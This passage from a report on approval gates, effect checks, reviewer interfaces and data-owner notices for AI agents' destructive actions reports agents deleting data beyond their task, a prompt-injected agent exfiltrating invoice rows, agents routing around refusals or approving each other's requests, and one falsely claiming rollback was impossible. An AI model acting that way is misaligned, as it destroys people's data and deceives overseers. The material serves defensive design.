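Retries are harder because an action may have succeeded even if no reply arrives. If the connection drops after the executor sends the $75,000 supplier payment, sending it again might pay the supplier twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach an idempotency key, a unique number that lets the receiving system recognize and ignore a repeated request. They derive the key from the approval record, so every retry has the same one. This works only if the bank's system supports these keys.

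*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system, EffectMatch. When a reply is lost, EffectMatch treats the approval as used, records the result as unknown and blocks any later work that depends on it until someone has established what happened. Another attempt needs new approval. This is safer for a payment or a deletion. It takes someone time, but lost replies should be rare.

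The gate itself can also break. A gate fails closed if it refuses the action when a check is broken or gets no answer. For example, He and Yu's executor refuses high-risk actions if it can't obtain the current list of withdrawn approvals. When Jing broke parts of the system, for instance by removing the policy file or making the log unwritable, it failed closed in 87.5% of tests. A company should run similar tests instead of assuming that its gate will fail closed.

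Failing closed can also hide faults. In Jing's system, a programming error made two kinds of request fail every time. The gate turned each failure into a refusal, so the system merely looked stricter. Someone has to investigate unexplained refusals as well as unexplained deletions.

A gate that refuses everything during an outage may itself bring the shop down, so the company needs an emergency route. Bhadane and colleagues provide "break-glass" access, meaning privileged access that people use only in an emergency and that is logged. In their paper, He and Yu object to any route around the gate, because it removes the evidence of who did what. They send emergency actions through the same gate, with narrower permissions, approvals that expire quickly and a compulsory review afterwards. They list abuse of emergency procedures as a remaining risk.

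Their version suits the retailer better. If the disk reaches 99% on a Saturday night, an on-call manager could waive the notice period for adding storage or moving the archive to another disk. Either would make room without destroying finance's data. Only a person should be able to declare the emergency.

### Checking the result before saving it

An approved command can have effects that nobody approved. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and the agent sends exactly that command. But a database trigger, a small program that runs automatically when data changes, also inserts a notification. The command returns success, and a check on the command alone would find nothing wrong.

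EffectMatch requires the company to state the expected changes in advance. On PostgreSQL, it runs the command inside a transaction, which the database can still undo, and records every change to the tables it monitors. If these changes exactly match the approved ones, it commits the transaction. If any change is extra, missing or different, or if EffectMatch can't be sure that it observed everything, it rolls the transaction back. It also saves the decision so that another program doesn't later continue as if the invoice had been paid.

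Some systems can't hold a change like this. A bank, for example, can't provisionally send money and let the customer inspect the result. For these systems, EffectMatch restricts what the request can contain and afterwards reads back as much of the result as it can. A mismatch stops later steps but doesn't undo the payment.

If the retailer uses MySQL or MariaDB, which can't roll back a dropped table as PostgreSQL can, the executor can only check the facts beforehand and rely on a tested backup. EffectMatch's PostgreSQL version is built for changes to rows and for operations registered in advance, so dropping a whole table would probably need extra work. It also locks the monitored tables until the comparison is finished. This is harmless for an archive that nobody writes to, but locking the table of new orders could delay sales.

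### What each design measured

The teams measured different things, so the results don't rank the designs. The IBM work is a conference demonstration, and the others are preprints.

| Design | Test | Without the design | With the design | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing | 117 dangerous commands | 98.3% permitted | 7.7% permitted | 6 of 54 harmless tasks refused |
| Bhadane and colleagues | 23 scripted actions that should not take effect | 15 took effect | 1 took effect | Referrals to a person rose from 5 to 14 of 43 |
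| Zhang and colleagues | 117 incorrect results in 12 business tasks, each run three times per fault | 117 saved | 0 saved | 0 of 36 correct results refused |
| Shlomov and colleagues | 27 insurance tasks, GPT-OSS-120B model | 75% completed | 100% completed | Tokens (units of text processed) rose from 26,200 to 40,000 |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 999 synthetic workflow plans | No comparison | All classified correctly | No valid plan rejected |
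| He and Yu | 2,500 attempts using 500 labelled requests | No figure given | 0.4% unsafe admissions | No false denial rate given |

Jing's test used commands written to get past the checks, and its result owes much to an operating-system sandbox, which is separate from the approval gate and limits the files a program can change. A simple filter on the command text reduced the share of commands permitted from 98.3% to 43.6%, the full set of policy checks reduced it to 30.8%, and the sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The last figure was calculated from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 relevant commands against the real one, 5 (7.6%) took effect, but none of them was among the five the model had predicted. The sandbox also caused all six refusals of harmless tasks, because it blocked some locations that the gate allowed. A company that uses both should give them the same boundaries.

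Bhadane and colleagues compared their design with one they had deliberately built never to recheck an approval, which explains the 15 failures. They acknowledge that a gate that only applied current policy at execution could catch many of the same changes. The rise in referrals is more useful for planning a deployment, although it too comes from 42 cases the researchers wrote themselves. In the one remaining failure, the action was still valid when it left the controller, but the facts changed before the outside system completed it.

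EffectMatch has the most direct evidence that a gate can stop a harmful result. The study introduced four kinds of fault into shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, with approved outcomes derived from the original requests and business rules. A simpler safeguard that undid the work whenever a tool reported an error accepted all 117 incorrect results, because these faults produced no error. In a larger test on 206 tasks, EffectMatch kept all 618 correct results, while the simpler safeguard discarded 21 because the agent had met an error and recovered from it. For those 206 tasks, however, the approved outcome was the saved result of an earlier clean run. A company has no such result to copy and must write down the expected changes for each kind of action, which may take more work than any other part of the method.

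In a separate test on 26 back-office tasks, Shlomov and colleagues at IBM raised the agent's success rate from 46.2% to 78.2% by adding five policies. The policies gave the agent guidance, such as which tools were unreliable and how to calculate an average. None of them paused an action for a person to approve. The results are evidence that written procedures help agents finish their work, but the only evidence for the approval pause is the demonstration.

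Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the mechanism. They inserted faults, such as a missing approval step, into 999 plans, and their checking program found every fault. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past reviews, but they did not test whether an agent could get around the executor. He and Yu ran their prototype on one workstation with simulated target systems. A valid signature proves only that the required checks took place, and their prototype still had a 0.4% rate of unsafe admissions. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their system can establish that a reviewer approved an exact action on recorded evidence, but not whether the reviewer was right to approve it.

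## Giving the approver what is needed to decide

An approval gate cannot make an approver careful, so the retailer has to choose approvers who are likely to notice a mistake and give them enough information to do so.

### Who should approve

For `orders_archive`, the retailer could ask another engineer on the operations team to approve the action. That engineer would answer quickly and notice a wrong database name, but shares the team's interest in freeing the disk and may not know what finance does with old orders. The head of operations, who owns the system, has more authority but the same interest, and may not know either. The change board is slower, but its members come from several departments, so one of them may ask whether finance still needs the table.

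Some actions need two approvers, which helps most when the two know different things. For the $75,000 payment, one person could check the bank details against the supplier's record and another could check that the goods arrived. A second engineer who looks only at the same command adds little. A restart mostly goes wrong for technical reasons, so a peer can approve it. The main risk in deleting the archive is that another department needs the data, so the change board should make that decision.

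The person who gave the agent its task should not approve its actions, because they would in effect be approving their own proposal. Coding tools normally send approval prompts to that person. This protects users somewhat against their agent's mistakes, but it doesn't give the company a second opinion.

If a company gives the second role to another agent, two parties will have agreed on paper, but nobody outside the agents will have checked the request. Jing cites Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers, which recommends several agents where compliance rules apply and mentions financial firms in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Jing also quotes a warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Suppose the retailer adds a reviewing agent that the operations agent can write to. The operations agent could reword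 a rejected request until the reviewer accepts it. If both run on the same model and read the same disk metrics, they may also overlook the same fact.

*AuthorityLens* (2026), a preprint on who can do what in systems with several agents, distinguishes two effects of adding an agent: authority separation, where more parties must act together before something happens, and authority replication, where one more party can do it alone. In the paper's example of replication, a case handler gains direct access to payments and can then pay compensation alone. If the retailer's reviewing agent could release deletions by itself, it would add a second route to deletion instead of a check on the existing one.

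*L3M* (2026), a preprint that describes software for running agents, builds in some of these limits. An agent may grant permissions to agents it has started but never to itself, and only a person can give certain approvals. In one of its examples, one agent builds a program and a second agent runs it but cannot change it. Dividing work between agents in this way is useful, but for the actions that the retailer holds for approval, at least one approver should still be a person. Otherwise, an agent could start another agent to approve its request.

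### The same request, written twice

Many tools would show the approver little more than this:

```
The operations agent wants to run a command on shop_prod:

    DROP TABLE orders_archive;

    [Approve]   [Reject]
```

The approver can see that the command deletes a table in production. The name suggests old data that nobody uses, and nothing on the screen contradicts that. A fuller request for the same command could look like this:

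```
PERMANENT DELETION IN PRODUCTION

Original task:      "Disk on shop_prod is 95% full. Keep the shop
                    taking orders."
Exact command:      DROP TABLE orders_archive;
Rows affected:      2,000,000 (all), with names and addresses
Data owner:         Finance. Notified 09:00, no reply yet.
Dependent reports:  2 (revenue by quarter, refunds by year). They run
                    outside the database, so it won't block the command.
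Backup:             02:00 today, on a separate account.
                    Nobody has tested restoring this table.
Legal hold:         UNKNOWN. The gate can't read the lawyers' register.
Combined effect:    Deletes every archived order and breaks two finance
                    reports. Only the untested backup could reverse it.
Other options:      Add disk space from the reserve (no approval needed).
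Agent's reason:     "Frees space at once. New orders never use this
                    table." (not verified)

[Approve]  [Reject this command]  [Reject any deletion from this table]
```

A board member who reads the second version has several reasons to wait. The original task did not ask for any deletion, finance has not replied, and there is a way to make room without losing data.

The gate should collect these facts directly from the database and the backup system, and label the agent's stated reason as coming from the agent. SaaStr's agent falsely wrote that no rollback was possible, and an approver who relied on such a statement would base the decision on false information.

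The backup line in the approval request should give the backup's location and the result of testing it. The agents that Kaya and colleagues tested often deleted a copy stored beside the original table, so an approver would have learned little from "a copy exists". If the gate can't read the lawyers' register of legal holds, the legal hold field should be marked "unknown", because an approver could take an empty field to mean there is no hold.

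### Testing four kinds of request

In the preprint *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much such information improves people's decisions. In their starting example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool, recipient and file name are all fine. The reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier copying step and the user's restriction.

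The team derived four principles for a request, and the longer version above follows them:

- Quote the user's original instruction word for word.
- Show the exact action, as a trusted program recorded it and not as the agent described it.
- State in one place what the action and the earlier steps would do together.
- Let the reviewer check each claim, and show missing evidence as missing.

The team recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant made 12 decisions about email, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960. Half of the proposals were harmful.

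| Interface | What it showed | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plain log | Also the original instruction and all earlier events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
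| Consequence summary | The same facts as the log, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful proposals that reviewers approve, fell by more than half between the first interface and the last. Most of that drop, 22.5 of 30.8 percentage points, came from giving reviewers the facts. Compared with a plain log of the same facts, the summary had an adjusted estimate of 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the summary may have made no difference. A retailer that can only attach the facts as a plain list should probably do so now and work on the layout later.

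With the extra information, the share of legitimate actions that reviewers refused (the false denial rate) rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. Even with the fullest interface, reviewers approved almost one in four harmful proposals. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the summary and the log each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

These figures may not apply to a change board. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance. Their participants were not professional reviewers, and on average half the requests they saw were harmful. A board that sees one harmful request a year may be less alert. On the other hand, board members know their own company, an advantage the volunteers could not have.

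The team's program, which tracks which files came from which sources, raised a correct alert in 107 of 120 harmful test cases. It caught 86.2% of the cases in which the harm depended on earlier steps, but only 63.8% when it received incomplete records. A confident summary based on incomplete records could mislead a reviewer more than a long log would, and the team has not yet tested whether reviewers would notice.

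### Approval fatigue

The participants in that study spent about 20 minutes on their decisions, but a user of a coding agent may face hundreds of prompts in one session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). People lose attention when they have to approve request after request, an effect called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. Hyrax, in a secondhand account of the same announcement, describes a more direct test in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, according to the same account, people reject 39% of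 the plans the agent proposes. They seem to read a whole plan more carefully than a single command, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Practitioners describe the same habit. For the preprint *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, so the true level of care may be lower.

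The survey results are more encouraging for destructive actions. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 23.4% would never let an agent delete files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether the action is reversible and how to undo it, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if it is irreversible.

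They also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because people may only have been tired or in a hurry. So before the retailer moves actions that people always approve into the "run and notify" group, as it plans to, someone should check whether each approval in a sample was right.

In a conference paper, Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files. Failed user review was a cause in 105. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid a constant stream of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not contain enough information to judge the action (some reports had both causes). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The analysis shows that too many prompts and too little information both contribute to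 failed reviews, and that more prompts of the same kind would not fix either problem. It can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely publish reports about prompts that worked.

### Fewer questions

One remedy is to let people decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, including permanently deleting an old timesheet.

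One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model had flagged. A third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people with their own rules blocked 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided every time and 53.9% in the group with the model. The adjusted difference from the group that decided every time was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

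The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. In this group, 148 unwanted actions ran, and participants had approved 133 of them at the prompt. When the agent asked to delete the timesheet, 17 of 29 participants approved, compared with 12 of 34 in the group without rules.

Fatigue doesn't easily explain this, because the rule writers saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, and still approved a larger share. The study can't establish why. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a system protects people.

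Yan's preprint has a weaker design because only the first participants were assigned to the three groups at random. Yan later recruited more people for the rules group only. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the difference between the rules group and the first group was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. The participants also judged invented errands, which may matter less to them than a company's database would to its staff.

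The retailer should use "ask" sparingly. A firm rule, such as its ban on deleting backups, avoids a prompt that a tired person might approve.

A refusal also needs a clear scope. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests and then couldn't tell whether the agent, which had carried on in another way, still respected the refusals. Kaya and colleagues' agents similarly used `DELETE` on a table that they could not drop. The longer request above therefore has two reject buttons. If the board rejects all deletions from the table, the gate should store that as a deny rule, so that a reworded request doesn't come back an hour later.

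Zhong and colleagues suggest replacing many small approvals with one review at the end. They built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area while the agent works. The user then sees all the changes together and saves or discards them. The agent still has to ask before reading a protected file, because a password leak can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed 99% of the tasks with it and 98% without. A program stood in for the user in these tests, so they don't show how well people review the changes.

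### A second model that sees a trial run

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. To address this, Anthropic built auto mode, in which a second model judges the agent's commands and stops those that look dangerous.

Most reviewers of this kind read only the request and the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, a preprint, give an example of why that falls short. The command `make clean && make` deletes temporary files in one project, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because the effect depends on a separate file that the project contains. Their system, CAPER, tries the command out before anyone decides:

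1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without network access and records what happens.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and passwords read. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record.
4. A second model reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report, and then allows or blocks the command.
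5. If the model allows it, CAPER keeps the result. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

The main test had 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each was paired with a safe task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. CAPER blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of the safe ones. Its median decision time was 3.2 seconds.

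The trial run helped mainly by preventing needless refusals. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it had to predict the effects from the code, it blocked the same share, although harm occurred in 3.9% of dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% when it had the observed effects. People would soon be tempted to switch off a reviewer that blocks so much legitimate work.

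SABER, the test of coding agents that Kaya and colleagues cite, includes 682 command-line tasks. Harm occurred in 6.7% of these tasks with CAPER, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with CAPER (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%), because it gave up or stopped to ask more often.

In a case resembling the retailer's, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which would also have dropped three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

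CAPER covers only commands typed into a shell, and a rollback restores only files inside the container, so it could not undo a payment or a change to a database on another server. A tool could also behave well in the trial and badly later, and the team did not test attackers who know how CAPER works. With a weaker reviewing model, harm occurred in 33.3% of dangerous tasks even with the report.

The retailer could adapt the idea by restoring last night's backup on a separate server and dropping `orders_archive` there. This would show how much space the command frees and finally test the backup.

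### Should a model replace the human approver?

On the available numbers, the case for treating a model's flag as a refusal is strong. In the test that Hyrax describes, Anthropic's model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), compared with 13.6% for the testers, and it did not get worse as the session went on. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, along with three that the task required. The participants then approved 46.1% of the unwanted actions it had flagged, none of which would have run if a flag had meant refusal.

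*Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a TechRadar opinion piece by Markus Nispel of the network company Extreme Networks, argues that approval becomes an empty formality as systems prove reliable, and that people should review outcomes instead of single actions. Reviewing outcomes suits changes that the retailer can reverse, such as adding disk space, but not the deletion of the archive, because a reviewer who discovers the mistake the next morning may be unable to restore the data.

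The comparison between people and models is also not entirely fair. Anthropic, which sells the product, compared a model with people working through a stream of prompts, whereas a change board considers one documented deletion. When Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had the full facts, they stopped about three-quarters of harmful proposals, but their cases were different, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

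Models also miss things. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that in Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of real cases of an agent going too far. It also quotes Anthropic's caution that auto mode should not simply replace careful human review where a mistake on important systems would do serious damage.

The most serious objection is that a trial run cannot supply all the knowledge a reviewer needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the model may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it lacks context about the environment. Both are true in the case of the full disk. A trial run would show that the command deletes a table and frees space, which is what the agent set out to do. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, Claude similarly saw that a deployment script had deleted the source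 folder and accepted this as normal. Claude was judging its own work there, so a separate reviewer might have done better. But in the full-disk case, any reviewer would need to know that finance depends on the archive, and that information has to come from finance or from a list of who uses which data.

Wu and colleagues recommend human review alongside CAPER for high-stakes actions. The retailer could let a model reject a held action but never approve one. The deletion would then go ahead only if the model did not reject it and the board approved it. This is authority separation in the sense of *AuthorityLens*. If either could approve the deletion alone, the model would only add a faster way to delete the archive.

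The board should see the effects that the trial run recorded, but not the model's verdict, because people may simply follow the verdict. Hossain and colleagues similarly left verdicts out of their interface so that reviewers had to judge the consequence themselves. A model can have more authority over the "run and notify" actions. Nobody reviews those beforehand, so even an imperfect check is an improvement if it blocks little legitimate work.

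## Notifying the data owner

The change board may not know that an auditor wants `orders_archive` next week, so the gate has to notify finance as well. Many policies require notifying the owner but don't specify whether the owner can stop the action.

### Telling, waiting for objections and asking for consent

The instruction can mean any of three duties, which differ mainly in what happens if the owner says nothing.

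| Duty | When the owner hears | If the owner says nothing | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the owner afterwards | After the action | The action stands | Adding disk space from the reserve |
| Giving time to object | Before the action, with a deadline | The action goes ahead | Taking the archive out of use while keeping it recoverable |
| Asking for consent | Before the action | The action does not run | Deleting the archive permanently |

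Telling the owner afterwards is enough when the owner loses nothing by the action. An objection window suits actions that the owner might oppose but the company can still reverse if the objection comes late. Consent is necessary when a mistake would be permanent and the owner knows things that nobody else does. It is also the slowest option, because work stops whenever the owner is away, so a company should not require it for every action.

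Data protection law already distinguishes approval from notice with a chance to object. When a supplier that handles personal data for a client wants to pass work to a subcontractor, the client may have approved specific subcontractors or given general permission. With general permission, the client should hear of any change and be able to object, according to National Law Review's summary of draft European guidance. *Processing agreements*, a guide by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that the contract should set the time limit for an answer and how the two sides will communicate. The retailer should agree on both points with finance before it sends the first notice.

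General rules for system changes may not cover the data owner. SPARTA's *CM-3(1)* reproduces a control from NIST, the American standards institute. It requires a company to notify the approvers, highlight requests they haven't answered in time, block the change until they approve, and tell chosen staff when it is complete. It does not give a data owner time to object.

### Finding the owner

The gate can look up the owner in a data catalogue, in tags or in an on-call list. A data catalogue lists a company's tables, what they contain and who owns them. Tags are labels that engineers attach to servers and storage, such as `owner=operations`. An on-call list shows who is on duty now.

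These sources can list different owners for the same data. The retailer's catalogue lists finance as the owner of `orders_archive`, but the server's tag lists operations, which runs the machine. The on-call list gives an engineer who can restart the database but doesn't know what the auditor needs. The gate should therefore follow the catalogue and use a tag only if the catalogue has no entry. Once the gate has identified the department to contact, it can use the on-call list to reach someone quickly.

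The data owner needs to be notified, not only the person who gave the agent its task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a preprint, describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret for someone other than the agent's owner. A notice sent only to the person with the secret would not have reached the owner, who could no longer use the server.

If the catalogue lists no owner, the gate should hold the action and send the catalogue's maintainer a request to find one. Accounts that have recently read the table can help identify the owner. The gate should check the listed owner against the staff directory each time and contact their manager if they have left the company. Listing a role and a deputy instead of one person avoids most such cases. If a table has several owners, all of them should get the notice, and an objection from any one should stop the action. Requiring consent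 from all of them would let one absent person block the action, so the company should name a lead owner in advance.

The agent's account should not have permission to edit the catalogue or the tags. Otherwise, the agent could change who gets the notice, perhaps while tidying them up. Tags can also control recovery. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced a service that keeps deleted storage volumes for a period the customer sets. Customers can use tags to choose which volumes it protects, so removing a tag could remove a volume's protection.

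### What the notice should contain

According to AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin*, the recycle bin shows each deleted volume's ID, size, type, time of deletion and time of permanent deletion. An engineer can use these details, but the head of finance won't recognize a volume ID. A notice needs to describe the data in terms the owner will recognize and explain what will stop working.

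The notice must also explain how to object. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), a preprint about AI re-creations of people who have died, usefully recommends publishing who may object, what evidence they need, whether the disputed item is paused meanwhile, who decides, and whether anyone can appeal. The pause matters most here, because without it the deletion could run while people are still discussing the objection.

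For the archive, the gate could send this:

```
To:           Finance data owner, deputy, shared finance mailbox
Subject:      Reply by Tuesday 09:00: archived orders

What:         All 2,000,000 archived customer orders
              (orders_archive on shop_prod)
Why:          The disk is 95% full. The operations agent proposed this.
Effect:       "Revenue by quarter" and "refunds by year" will stop working.
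Tuesday:      If nobody objects, we take the table out of use.
              You can get it back for at least 7 days.
After that:   We delete it permanently only if you agree.
To object:    [Keep it]  [Keep it until a date]  or phone the change desk.
              You don't need to give a reason to stop the process.
Who decides:  The change board. You can appeal to the finance director.
```

The notification should distinguish a planned deletion from a completed one. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes a Railway volume that remained visible after the API had confirmed its deletion. The customer assumed the command had failed and ran it again, but Railway had queued the volume for deletion and was keeping it for 48 hours. The customer suggested the reply "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would have ended the search "at the first attempt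 instead of the fifth". An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for another way to delete the data.

That customer's restore link came only by email, and the dashboard didn't show the volume. In *Volume restore button not working*, another Railway customer had to try the emailed link several times before it worked. The retailer should offer a second way to object, such as the phone number in the notice.

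### Sent, delivered or acknowledged

A message counts as sent when the gate passes it to the mail system, delivered when the recipient's system confirms that it arrived, and acknowledged when a named person confirms that they have seen it.

Sending a notice is weak proof that the data owner has received or read it. IsDown's *Webhooks and email alerts may be delayed or skipped* (2025) reproduces a Railway status notice from 19 November 2025, when email was unreliable for about half an hour. If the objection window opened when the gate sent a message, a delay could take up part of the owner's time to object, and the owner could lose all of it if the message never arrived. A delivered message may also go unread while the owner is on holiday. Even an owner who has read the message may not act. In *Deleted data*, willykleitinho knew the date on which Railway would delete two volumes, but forgot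 about it and lost the data.

If the retailer started the window only when finance acknowledged the notice, an unopened message would block the action indefinitely, and the notice would in effect be a request for consent. Confirmed delivery to both the owner and the deputy is a reasonable standard for a reversible step, but a permanent deletion needs a reply. If the gate gets no confirmation of delivery within an hour, it should try another channel, and the window should not start until delivery is confirmed.

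The gate should send the notice itself and record the text, the recipients and each of these times. Finance should answer through its own login, so that an agent with access to a mailbox can't answer for it. The gate must also store the answer outside the agent's conversation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a preprint, reports that the agent OpenClaw deleted a Meta safety director's emails. She believed it had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarized its conversation history.

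No published study appears to measure how often owners read notices about an AI agent's actions, how often they object when they should, or how long they need. The evidence above comes mainly from product documentation and support threads, and customers mostly write to support when something has gone wrong. The nearest substitute might be data from companies' access reviews, in which managers check who has access to their systems, but a manager checking a list of accounts faces a different question from an owner with one day to save a table. The 24-hour window in the running example is therefore a judgment. The retailer should at least ensure every window includes a full working day, because a notice sent on Friday evening would otherwise expire on Saturday.

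### A day to object and a week to recover

A soft delete takes data out of use but keeps it recoverable for a fixed period. The retailer chooses seven days, which is also how long Replit (2025) keeps deleted databases. NetApp keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, and Qlik's *App deletion lifecycle events and soft-delete recovery* describes a 14-day window for analytics apps. Qlik recovers only the core app and permanently loses its tags, alerts and notes. A company should therefore test what a restore brings back.

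For the full disk, an ordinary soft delete has an awkward drawback, which is that the data still takes up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer couldn't deploy a new service because a deleted volume still counted toward the limit, and customers had no way to remove it early. The retailer therefore has to move the table to another disk. In PostgreSQL, the executor could run:

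```
ALTER TABLE orders_archive SET TABLESPACE holding_disk;
ALTER TABLE orders_archive RENAME TO orders_archive_pending;
```

The first command moves the rows and frees their space on the full disk, although any indexes need a separate command. The second makes the finance reports fail as they would after a real deletion, which may alert somebody who missed the notice. The board must approve these commands instead of `DROP TABLE`. The notice conditions for the two stages are:

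```
take out of use at t:       notified + 24 hours ≤ t
                            and finance has not objected
delete permanently at t:    taken out of use + 7 days ≤ t
                            and finance has consented
```

Suppose finance receives the notice at 9:00 on Monday and the board approves at 15:00. If finance objects at 16:00, the gate cancels the request and stores a deny rule for the table. Finance might also ask to keep the table until the audit ends, and the gate can store that date. The agent adds disk space in the meantime. If finance objects on Thursday, the table is already out of use, but an engineer can get the reports working again by renaming it.

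If nobody answers, the executor takes the table out of use on Tuesday at 9:00. Bhadane and colleagues require a system to log the expiry of a deadline before any action that depends on it, so the gate first records that the window closed without an objection. It then sends finance a second notice asking for consent to permanent deletion. If finance has not replied after seven days, the gate leaves the table in place and refers the question to the finance director. Keeping the table uses some storage, but silence is poor evidence that finance doesn't need the data. The quarterly revenue report may not run that week, so nobody would notice that it had stopped working.

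The permanent deletion needs a new check of the facts and a new approval, because the first approval expired on Tuesday evening. *Cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume* (egartei5) describes a Railway customer who accidentally deleted a database service, then recreated it with the original volume. The website was online again, but the volume was still scheduled for deletion until someone used the emailed link. The retailer's executor should refuse to delete a table that somebody has put back into use.

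Suppose disk usage is rising by one percentage point every 72 minutes. The remaining 5% will last six hours, so the disk will fill long before the objection window closes. Shortening the window to six hours would force finance to respond faster, and its staff may be in meetings all day. The agent should add space from the reserve early and tell finance afterwards. Railway's *Using Volumes* explains that its customers can normally enlarge a volume without downtime, but a completely full one may need a restart. If the reserve is empty, the on-call manager can use the emergency route to move the archive to another disk without renaming it. The reports pause during the move and then work as before.

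Deleting selected rows needs a different method. In *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, Willison reports a developer's argument against marking rows as deleted in the original table, because every other query then has to exclude them. The developer prefers to copy deleted rows into a separate table and delete the copies after a set period.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway introduced a similar delay in stages, starting with a 48-hour wait for deleted projects in March 2025 (Railway, 2025) and extending it to volumes that August (Railway, *Changelog #0252*, 2025). The extension did not cover deletions through the API, and another customer lost a volume that way on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS did (support thread *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway announced the fix for the API on 1 May, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

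Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, published before the PocketOS incident, describes the process:

1. The system marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
2. It emails the administrators.
3. It waits for someone to cancel or for the time to run out.
4. It restores the volume if someone cancels, and otherwise deletes it permanently.

An error during this process cancels the deletion. But in the published code, a request that lacked the user's identity or the change ID deleted the volume without waiting.

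The delay gives the data owner time to object after the deletion, and nobody has to identify the owner first. This suits a live database, because its loss is obvious. PocketOS's customers noticed the loss on Saturday morning, well within 48 hours. The delay would protect the retailer's archive less well, since weeks might pass before anyone looked for the table. Railway also sends the restore link to workspace administrators, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026). At the retailer, those administrators would be the operations team, which wanted the table deleted.

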